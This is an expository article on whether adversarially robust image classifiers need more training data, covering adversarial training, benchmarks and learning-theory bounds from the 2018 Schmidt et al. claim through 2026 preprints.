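# Does Adversarial Robustness Need Far More Training Data? The 2018 Forecast and What Followed

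## The 2018 claim that robust image classifiers need more training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts a person would not notice, and a neural network that had recognized the object now assigns it to another class, often with high confidence. Researchers have also produced adversarial examples for question answering and voice recognition, but the argument about training data concerns image classifiers.

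The claim began with a theoretical paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, in which Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that a classifier that withstands adversarial changes to its input can need many more training examples than one that is merely accurate. They stated this in terms of sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error.

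### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose a classifier g assigns an image x to its correct class c. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, a second image z is an adversarial example for g at x if

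$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

In words, the classifier gets z wrong, z lies within distance ε of the original, and z is still a valid image, with each of its d colour values between 0 and 1. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on this question measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value.

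The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d is 3,072. The usual radius is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value at once, each by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Researchers chose this radius because changes within it should not alter an image's true label.

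Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every permitted change to the image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the classifier still gets right. A better attack might fool it on more images, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

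### Adversarial training

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an attack that took a single step along the gradient.

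Their remedy was to change what the network minimizes. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here x is an image, y its label, D the distribution that the images come from, and δ the change the attacker makes. At each training step, the algorithm attacks the current batch of images (the inner maximization), then updates the network on the attacked versions (the outer minimization).

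The attack itself is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within ε of the original image x₀ and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each colour value, and every value moves in its direction by the same step size λ. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.

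PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many local maxima. As evidence for PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Their MNIST network had 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack. They called the CIFAR-10 figure "far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it, but did not mention a shortage of training images.

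### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The gap between 56.1% and 45.8% for one network shows why later work needed a fixed test. Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in the usual way of running PGD. The step size was fixed in advance, and a poor choice weakened the attack. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, also vanishes when the network is extremely confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

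Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that uses the same settings for every defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one maximizes cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's output scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the output scores and needs no gradients. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. They tested 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%.

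RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, is the public leaderboard built on this test. Its maintainers evaluate every submission with AutoAttack and also list a lower accuracy if another attack finds one. They admit only classifiers that AutoAttack can assess reliably, which excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization loop for each input. They also flag entries trained on extra data, because they say such data "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". The flag lets readers track the two kinds of entry separately. In July 2026 RobustBench was still the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a companion benchmark that adds undefended models for comparison.

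### What prompted the claim

In 2018, before AutoAttack or RobustBench existed, Schmidt and colleagues ran adversarial training on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and plotted accuracy under attack on the training and test images.

On MNIST the two curves stayed close together, and the network ended at around 90% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the network, a wide residual network, learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, yet its robust accuracy on the test images was only 47%. The gap between the two, the robust generalization gap, was about 50 percentage points. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so the network had learned to recognize new images well enough as long as nobody attacked them. (The paper prints "error" for this last figure, an evident slip for accuracy.)

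The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time was 47%, which was slightly too high. When Croce and Hein re-tested the network of Mądry and colleagues with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, with clean accuracy at 87.14%. About 44% is therefore the better figure for comparing the 2018 state of the art with a current leaderboard entry.

The curves narrow down the possible causes. If the optimization had failed, or if the network had been too small to represent a robust decision rule for the training images, robust accuracy would have been poor on those images too. Instead, the network's robustness did not generalize well from the training images to new ones, and the textbook remedy for that is a larger sample. The result was more surprising because properly tuned convolutional networks rarely overfit much on standard vision datasets. Three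 of the five authors, Schmidt, Tsipras and Mądry, had also worked on the 2017 paper, in which they had hoped larger networks would help, and they now emphasized data. The curves do not rule out the earlier view, though, because a network that already fits its training set might still generalize better if it were larger.

The contrast with MNIST also shows that the number of training images alone does not explain robustness. MNIST has 60,000 training images, only slightly more than CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had let the attacker change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, yet the attack lowered accuracy far less on MNIST.

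Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi had offered another explanation, deriving limits on robustness that hold for any classifier, even one with unlimited training data. By their account, these limits also apply to human vision. Schmidt and colleagues objected that people still recognize the altered images that fool current networks. A limit that applies equally to people and networks does not explain this difference.

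### Four claims

The 2018 paper contains four separate assertions, and different evidence bears on each.

1. In a simple mathematical model of the data, robust learning provably needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and no algorithm closes the gap. The model has two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, and the extra cost grows roughly with the square root of d.
2. Real images show a similar gap. Networks trained on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a large dataset of house-number photographs) needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy.
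3. CIFAR-10 may simply be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.
4. The extra cost depends on the data distribution, and for some distributions a suitable classifier avoids it altogether. The authors thought MNIST was close to such a case, because its pixels are nearly all black or white.

The first and fourth claims are mathematical and settled within their assumptions, but it remains open how closely those assumptions match photographs. The second is a measurement that others can repeat. The third is the one with practical consequences, and Schmidt and colleagues hedged it most. They wrote that current methods "may be unable" to do better on CIFAR-10, and they postulated that the difficulty of robust training stems "at least partially" from sample complexity.

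Schmidt and colleagues used the first claim to support the third. They argued that a hardness result for a simple problem is more significant because the problem is simple, since any richer distribution that can simulate the simple one inherits the hardness. That reasoning is sound for distributions that do contain the simple model. They did not prove that natural images are among them, so that part of their case depends on the subset experiments.

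### Two ways around the bound

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that one way real images might avoid the need for so much extra data is by being less noisy than the model assumes. The model's noise parameter σ sets how widely the members of a class scatter around their class average. The less they scatter, the fewer examples a learner needs to locate that average precisely, and the less data robustness requires. Nobody had measured an equivalent of σ for photographs, and Schmidt and colleagues only called it "conceivable" that the value is significantly smaller there.

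The other way to avoid the lower bound is to use prior knowledge. The bound applies to algorithms that must work for all, or most, possible positions of the class averages. It does not apply to a learner designed for the positions that occur in real image datasets and allowed to fail on the rest. Convolutional and pooling layers already supply some knowledge of this kind, for instance that an object stays the same when it moves within the frame. Schmidt and colleagues observed that conventional wisdom was against biasing networks with such priors, and suggested that robustness might be a reason to reconsider.

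This second exemption makes the third claim hard to refute. If a better architecture or training recipe raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without new images, a defender of the 2018 paper can reply that the new method supplies prior knowledge and that the claim covered only standard convolutional networks. If more images of the right kind did not improve robust accuracy, that would be clearer evidence against the claim.

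### How a lower bound became a forecast

Schmidt and colleagues did not predict when robust accuracy would improve, how many images CIFAR-10 would need, or how high robust accuracy could go, so "forecast" describes how readers took the paper. The square root of d, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, can't be converted into a number of photographs because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and applies to an artificial distribution. They also left open whether gaps wider than the square root of d are possible.

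The change is visible in the first lines of the papers that cite the 2018 claim. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) opened *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* with the "finding" that training for robustness "requires substantially larger datasets" than standard classification, which they called a key hurdle for deployment. In the abstract of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) wrote that "many previous works" had found that robust generalization takes significantly more labeled data. They included the qualifier "in certain cases" only in the introduction.

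Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), a team that included Schmidt, gave the most careful version of the claim in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They called sample complexity a "possible reason" for the small gains in robustness so far, and specified that the proof concerned a simple model. That model, they added, was the only known formal example of a gap in sample complexity between standard and robust classification. All three teams took the proof as a reason to look for more images.

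By 2021 the claim was being stated even more strongly. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) first says cautiously that recent work "argues" for substantially larger datasets, but a few pages later it says robust models are "known to require" an amount of data polynomial in the number of input dimensions. The polynomial comes from the two-cloud model. The 2018 experiments on photographs compared robust with clean accuracy at different training-set sizes, but did not test how the data requirement grows with input dimension.

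## Proofs for two simple data models

Schmidt and colleagues proved their results for two artificial distributions, each with two classes. The Gaussian model, which gives the √d result, has one bell-shaped cloud of points per class. In the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and only linear classifiers need the extra training data. Clean error and robust error are one minus clean accuracy and one minus robust accuracy.

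### The Gaussian model

The model has one unknown, a vector θ with d coordinates and length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. A fair coin flip gives each example its label y, either +1 or −1, and the example itself is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g ,$$

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal values. One class therefore clusters around θ and the other around −θ, each with scatter σ.

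Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in each coordinate is then much larger than the signal, so any single coordinate is only weak evidence of the class. Someone who knew θ could still classify almost perfectly by combining the evidence from thousands of coordinates, but the learner has to estimate θ from examples.

One labeled example (x, y) is enough for low clean error. The classifier uses the weight vector w = yx, which equals θ plus noise, and labels a new point x′ by the sign of ⟨w, x′⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For a fixed w and a new example (x′, y′), y′⟨w, x′⟩ has a normal distribution with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. The clean error is therefore Φ(−⟨w, θ⟩/(σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the mean is two standard deviations above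 zero, for instance, the error is Φ(−2), or about 2%.

The noise in w is unrelated to θ and mostly cancels in the inner product, so ⟨w, θ⟩ is close to d. Most of the length of w comes from noise, so ‖w‖₂ is close to σ√d. The fraction is then about √d/σ². If σ = c·d^(1/4), this equals 1/c² in every dimension, and a small enough c gives a clean error below 1%. If σ grew faster than d^(1/4), a single example would not be enough for large d.

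### Why robustness takes more examples

An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε does best to push every coordinate against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a linear classifier the robust error thus has an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state for a more general version of the model:

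$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

The noise in w does little harm on unaltered inputs because it cancels across coordinates. But an attacker gains ε|wᵢ| from every coordinate, including those where the weight is pure noise, so the effects of the noise add up under attack.

Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. While that noise is still much larger than the true weights, the learned weights have an average absolute value of about 0.8σ/√n, so the attacker reduces the signal in each coordinate, which is about 1, by about 0.8εσ/√n. The classifier does better than chance only once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d, that threshold grows like ε²√d.

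The formal version by Schmidt and colleagues covers values of ε up to 1/4. With high probability, the averaged classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. For attacks with ε below ¼·d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.

### The lower bound

Schmidt and colleagues proved that replacing averaging with another learning algorithm would not reduce the number of examples needed. Their proof covers every function that turns n examples into a classifier, with no limit on computing power.

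They let θ itself be random, with independent standard normal coordinates, which gives it a length of about √d. Multiplying each training example by its label turns the training set into n noisy copies of θ, with average z̄. By Bayes' rule, what the learner can know about θ after seeing them is a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z , \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n} \text{ in each coordinate.}$$

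Given the training set, a new example of class +1 therefore has a normal distribution centred on μ′, and a new example of class −1 has the same distribution but centred on −μ′. When n is small, every coordinate of μ′ is small.

The attacker subtracts μ′ from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1, which is allowed as long as no coordinate of μ′ is larger than ε. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on the origin. If the classifier labels a share p of that distribution +1, it misclassifies a share 1 − p of class +1 and a share p of class −1, so its average error is one half whatever p is.

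It remains to check how often the move is legal. Each coordinate of μ′ is normal with variance n/(σ²+n), and the largest of d standard normal values stays below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. It follows that the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}.$$

With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the right-hand side is a constant times ε²√d/log d. The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log d. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an error of one half under any attack, so no learner needs to have a higher error than that.

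This argument doesn't apply to ordinary learning, because μ′ can be tiny in each coordinate and still be long overall, and a classifier on unaltered inputs benefits from the whole length. Older bounds based on margins (the distance between the data and the decision boundary) don't show this difference between ordinary and robust learning, since for this model they predict a data requirement that grows with d even without an attacker.

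The attacker in this proof is weak in that its shift depends only on the training set and the class, so the same perturbation works on every input of a class and against every classifier. Schmidt and colleagues connected this to transferability, the observation that adversarial images made to fool one network often fool another. Their bound also covers an adversary who can only move the class averages between training and testing, not change individual inputs.

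The error is an average over random values of θ, which is why a learner with prior knowledge of θ can escape the bound.

### A worked example at the size of a CIFAR-10 image

Let d = 3,072 and let every coordinate of θ equal 1. Let σ = 0.6·d^(1/4) ≈ 4.47 and ε = 0.25, a quarter of the signal in each coordinate.

With one training example, ⟨w, θ⟩ is typically about 3,072, ‖w‖₂ about 254 and ‖w‖₁ about 11,220. On unaltered inputs, the average score is 3,072/(4.47 × 254) = 2.71 standard deviations above zero, so the clean error is about 0.3%. The attacker lowers the average score by 0.25 × 11,220 = 2,805, which leaves it only 0.24 standard deviations above zero, so the robust error is about 41%.

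| Examples averaged | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 2% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.5% |

These are typical values. The robust error commonly varies between a third and a half, depending on which single training example is drawn.

More data closes the gap between robust and ordinary error. A learner who knew θ exactly would have negligible robust error here (Φ(−9.3)), so the whole 41% comes from not knowing θ well enough. But robust learning needs only about four examples to get near the error that ordinary learning reaches with one, far fewer than √d = 55.

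Schmidt and colleagues' explicit constants also give bounds far from these figures. At these settings, their lower bound excludes low robust error only for n below 0.02, so it rules out no actual sample size. Their general bound for the averaged classifier guarantees 1% robust error only from 95 examples onwards, although four are enough. With ε kept at 0.25 and σ at 0.6·d^(1/4), the lower bound would not exclude learning from even one example until the dimension reached about 39 million, the number of values in a 13-megapixel colour photograph.

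The theorem gives the rate at which the number of examples needed for robustness grows with d. If d increases a hundredfold and everything else scales as the model prescribes, that number increases about tenfold, while ordinary learning still needs one example.

### The Bernoulli model

The second model is as hard as the first to learn for clean accuracy, but differs in how hard it is to learn robustly. The unknown θ is a vector of +1s and −1s. Each coordinate of an example equals that coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + τ, and the opposite value otherwise. The bias τ corresponds to 1/σ in the first model, and Schmidt and colleagues let it shrink like d^(−1/4). At d = 3,072, a bias of about 0.17 is enough for their guarantee of 1% clean error from one example, which means each coordinate matches yθ about two times in three.

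Linear classifiers have the same problem as before. At this bias, the classifier built from one example has an average score of 4τ², or 0.11, per coordinate, and the attacker can reduce that score by ε per coordinate. An attack with ε of about 0.11 therefore raises its robust error to one half. Averaging more examples helps, but even a linear classifier that uses the true θ has an average score of only 2τ, or 0.33, per coordinate. Above ε = 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it has.

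Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers, in the range where they can work, need on the order of ε²d/log d examples. The relevant ε is now of order d^(−1/4), so the requirement is about √d, up to the logarithm, as in the Gaussian model. The reason is also similar. With few examples, the evidence on each bit of θ is barely better than a coin flip, so the learned weights match the true pattern only slightly more often than chance, and the attacker can exploit all of them.

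A small change to the classifier removes the need for extra training data. Before applying the weights, the modified classifier replaces every positive coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. If ε is below 1, an attacker can shrink a coordinate, for example from 1 to 0.4, but can't change its sign, so this thresholding step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from a single example then has the same low error under attack as on unaltered inputs.

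The rounding step doesn't contradict the lower bound for the Bernoulli model, because that bound covers only linear classifiers. Rounding works in this model because the classifier's designer knows in advance which values are possible, and that knowledge substitutes for the missing examples. No similar step exists for the Gaussian model, where every real number is possible and an altered coordinate looks like an ordinary noisy one. Schmidt and colleagues found that a thresholding layer also helped networks on MNIST, though not on CIFAR-10.

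### How far the attack shrinks the signal

The √d in the Gaussian theorem applies to a setting where the noise is low relative to the total signal and every class average has length √d. Dan and colleagues generalized this setting to allow any distance between the classes, noise with any covariance, and any attack whose permitted changes form a convex set symmetric about zero, which includes the ℓ∞ attack.

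The central quantity is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. The ordinary ratio is the distance between the two class averages in units of the noise, and it determines the lowest clean error any classifier can reach. The adversarial ratio uses the distance that remains after the attacker moves each class average as close to the other as the attack limits allow. If this ratio is r, the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). When the attack is ℓ∞ and the noise is equal and independent across coordinates, the attacker moves each coordinate of the average towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. In the worked example, the ratio falls from 24.8 to 18.6.

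Two problems that are equally easy on clean data can differ greatly in difficulty under attack. Dan and colleagues compare a class average with 6/√d in every coordinate to one with 6 in a single coordinate and zero elsewhere, both with unit noise. In both cases, the best classifier's clean error is about one in a billion. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by ε = 6/√d removes the spread-out signal, so no classifier beats a coin flip, but barely weakens the concentrated signal when d is large.

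They then proved upper and lower bounds on the excess robust error, meaning the amount by which a learned classifier falls short of the best possible one. Both bounds have the form

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n}$$

up to lower-order factors in r. The lower bound comes from a reduction. Any classifier that is robust on the original two clouds must also be accurate, with no attacker present, on two clouds whose centres the attacker has already moved together. Robust learning at adversarial ratio r is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning at ratio r. The matching upper bound shows that it is hardly any harder. In this family of problems, the price of robustness is the loss of signal and almost nothing else.

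The amount of extra data needed for robustness varies enormously. Suppose the noise has size 1 and the attacker can change an input by at most ε in Euclidean length. If μ is the class average, the attack changes the exponent in the bound by about ε‖μ‖₂, which multiplies the excess error by roughly e^(ε‖μ‖₂). This factor is a constant when ε is below 1/‖μ‖₂ and polynomial in d when ε is around (log d)/‖μ‖₂. It can be exponential in d for still larger attacks on well-separated classes. Because the excess error falls as 1/n, the number of examples needed to reach a given excess error grows by the same factor. Gaps wider than √d, which Schmidt and colleagues had left open as a possibility, therefore occur, though the largest ratios arise where the clean error is already too close to zero for the difference to be noticeable.

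Dan and colleagues also found that the averaged classifier can have a higher robust error than the best classifier even with unlimited data, because of how it sets its weights. Its weights converge to the class average θ, which is the best direction for unaltered inputs, while the best robust weights follow the shrunken average. The two directions coincide in the worked example because every coordinate is equal. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and ε = 0.1, Dan and colleagues used an average with one strong coordinate and 49 of size exactly 0.1, which the attacker can erase. The averaged classifier still gives weight to those 49. With a strong coordinate of 1.1, the formula above gives it a robust error of 19.9% with unlimited data, against 15.9% for the best classifier.

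Their bounds apply to large samples. The classifier that achieves the upper bound needs an invertible estimate of the noise covariance, which takes more than d examples, so the formula doesn't apply to the first few rows of the table above.

### When more data hurts

Two 2020 papers by overlapping teams at Yale examine how extra data affects the clean error of a robustly trained model: *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi) and *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues). Both describe the 2018 theorem as requiring on the order of d examples, but its bound for the Gaussian model is of order √d/log d.

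Min and colleagues used the Gaussian model with a linear loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, and capped the size of each weight at W. They reported three regimes, depending on how ε compares with μ, the size of the signal in a coordinate. When ε is small, the loss on unaltered test data falls with every added example. When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again. When ε is at least μ, the loss eventually rises with every added example. Chen and colleagues found that, as training examples are added, the gap in loss on unaltered data between a robust and an ordinary model first widens and then closes if ε is below the signal, but keeps widening if ε is above it.

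The proofs have a flaw that affects part of this. They assume a closed-form solution in which the robust learner sets each weight to W·sign(u − ε·sign(u)), where u is the average of yx in that coordinate over the training set. When u is smaller in magnitude than ε, this formula gives the weight the opposite sign from u. That doesn't minimize the training loss under attack, which for one coordinate is −wu + ε|w|. With u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the formula gives w = −1, where the loss is 1.5. The loss is 0.5 at w = +1 and zero at w = 0.

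The true minimizer sets such weights to zero. With that correction, the clean loss falls steadily as n grows for every ε below μ, so the middle regime of Min and colleagues disappears. The strong regime remains but is milder. As n grows, the data show more clearly that the attacker can erase the signal, and the learner stops using the coordinate. The pattern that Chen and colleagues described for the gap also remains, but the gap's limiting size is halved.

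Min and colleagues also give evidence that doesn't depend on the formula. They constructed a two-dimensional problem in which the classes sit at heights μ and −μ along a row of positions, and the classifier is a step function that separates them. Making a training point robust pushes the step at least ε away from it. If ε exceeds 2μ, the step passes beyond the opposite class at that position, and the clean error grows with every additional example. If ε is below 2μ, the clean error is zero at any sample size. They also simulated a one-dimensional Gaussian problem with ordinary classification error and a signal of 1. More data helped when ε was at most 0.5 and hurt when ε exceeded 1. For ε between 0.7 and 1, the error rose and then fell. For a support vector machine in two dimensions, also with a signal of 1, more data began to hurt between ε = 0.5 and 0.7.

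These results don't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because the error that gets worse is clean error. In the strong regime of the Gaussian model, there is also no robust classifier to learn, because the attacker can erase the signal in every coordinate, which makes the adversarial ratio of Dan and colleagues zero. The results do undercut a hope readers could have taken from the 2018 paper, that a large enough training set would let a robust model match an ordinary one on unaltered images.

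### From the models to photographs

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness in *It Is All About Data* (2023). They noted that most formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussian or Bernoulli variables, whose assumptions are unrealistic for real datasets. Three of those assumptions matter most for the Gaussian model.

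In both models, each class has a single prototype, and its members differ from it only by random noise. The dogs in CIFAR-10 vary in breed, pose and background, and the average of their photographs is a blur. An ordinary classifier can therefore learn nearly everything in the model from one example, whereas no one has trained a good CIFAR-10 classifier from one picture per class. The proofs don't show whether the ratio between robust and ordinary data requirements is larger or smaller for photographs.

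The noise is also independent across coordinates, so each additional coordinate adds new evidence, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images are largely redundant. If every CIFAR-10 image were enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels by replacing each pixel with four copies, d would quadruple and the √d in the theorem would double. But a learner could average each block of four to recover the original problem, with the same ε, and would need no more images than before. The number of colour values is therefore a poor substitute for d when estimating how much more data larger images require.

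Finally, the best robust classifier in the Gaussian model is linear. The Bernoulli model shows that a single non-linear step can greatly reduce the training data needed for robustness when the data have the right structure, and photographs have many kinds of structure that a network might exploit.

The proofs do show, more narrowly, that a model can have low clean error and high robust error on the same data without the training method being at fault. Before 2018, it was reasonable to suspect that the method must be to blame. In the Gaussian model, however, every method fails at robustness until the sample is large enough. A shortage of data is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10, which can be tested by changing the number of training images and retraining.

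## Proofs that hold for every data distribution

Nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from, so learning theorists usually look for guarantees that hold for every distribution. Two preprints from August and September 2026 showed that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. This is compatible with the 2018 lower bound for the Gaussian model, because that bound concerns a distribution where ordinary learning needs unusually few examples.

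### Learning guarantees and VC dimension

These proofs use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning framework. A designer picks a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, before seeing any data. A learning rule receives n labeled examples and outputs a classifier. The rule succeeds if, for every distribution and with high probability, its output's error is at most η above that of the best classifier in the class. The robust version replaces ordinary error with robust error, and the attacker may swap an input x for any member of a fixed set, such as all images within ε of x. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class has zero error, or zero robust error in the robust version. The agnostic case drops that assumption.

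The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class is. A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labeling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Classifiers on a line that output +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Linear classifiers on inputs with d coordinates have a VC dimension of d + 1, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. The papers below write d for the VC dimension, but here d is the input dimension and v is the VC dimension.

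Ordinary learning needs on the order of v/η examples in the realizable case and v/η² in the agnostic case. The number depends on v because the class can label some set of v points in every possible way. The labels of some of these points then reveal nothing about the others, so a learner can only guess the label of a point it hasn't seen. If one point has nearly all the probability and the others share a probability of a few times η, the learner needs on the order of v/η draws to see most of them. Choosing any member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set comes close to this minimum.

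### A class that robust training cannot learn

The robust counterpart of that rule, the robust empirical risk minimizer, picks the member of the class with the fewest errors on the attacked training set. It is the idealized form of adversarial training. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this rule can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

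An example of their construction starts with 300 images, all labeled +1 and far enough apart that no two have a permitted altered version in common. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at 100 isolated points, its flaws, which are altered versions of 100 different images. The class has one classifier for every choice of 100 images out of the 300, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

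This class has a VC dimension of 1. To shatter two points, it would need one classifier that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 at only one. But no two classifiers share a flaw, so if one outputs −1 at both points, every other classifier outputs +1 at both.

All members of the class classify the unaltered images perfectly, so ordinary learning needs no data. Suppose the data come from only 200 of the 300 images, and the learner doesn't know which. One classifier is perfectly robust on this data because all its flaws are on the 100 images that never occur. After 100 random draws, the learner has typically seen 79 different images. The robust minimizer picks a classifier with no flaws on those, so its 100 flaws are all among the other 221 images, 121 of which occur in the data. On average, about 55 flaws fall on images that occur, which gives a robust error of about 27%. No other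 rule that picks from the class can do better on average, because nothing in the training set distinguishes the unseen images from one another.

Montasser and colleagues proved the general version for 3m images and m examples. For any learning rule that outputs a member of the class, there is a distribution on which the output's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. With a fixed number of images, such as 300, a larger sample would eventually solve the problem. They therefore combined infinitely many such constructions, one for each m, into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. For this class, enough examples would solve the problem on any one of these distributions, but no single sample size works for all of them.

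A learning rule is proper if it always outputs a member of the class, and improper if it may output something else. In the example, the classifier that outputs +1 everywhere has no flaws, but it isn't in the class. A majority vote of any three different members is identical to it, since at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

### The 2019 upper bound

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper rule based on voting can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, against any attacker. Their rule runs the robust minimizer on many small subsets of the training set and combines the classifiers this produces by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs that the current classifiers get wrong. The resulting majority vote is correct on every permitted version of every training example. They then reduced the number of voting classifiers until a limited number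 of training examples determined the whole vote. A classifier that depends on few examples and still fits all the others is unlikely to have fitted them by luck, which bounds its robust error on new inputs.

In the realizable case, their bound on the number of examples is v·v*/η, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for each subset, there is an input on which exactly that subset outputs +1. For linear classifiers v* is about as large as v, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, the product v·v* can therefore exceed 20,000, while the bound for ordinary learning has 10 in its place. The rule was also unusable in practice because it needed on the order of n^v runs of the robust minimizer, which is 10³⁰ for v = 10 and a thousand examples.

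From 2019 to 2026, the theory did not rule out that robust learning could need far more training data in the worst case. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence could be improved to a linear one. They also pointed out that an attacker can make learning easier. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, the only classifiers worth considering are the two that give every input the same label. In the realizable case, a single example is then enough to choose between them, even for a class with infinite VC dimension.

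### Majority votes over subsamples

Two of the 2019 authors answered the question separately. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) analyses bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Each resample consists of t draws with replacement from the first t training examples, where t is random and lies between n/4 and n − 1. Montasser trains each classifier by running the robust minimizer on its resample. In the realizable case, the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times v/n, so on the order of v/η examples are enough, exactly as in ordinary learning. His bound for the agnostic case has an additional factor of log² n.

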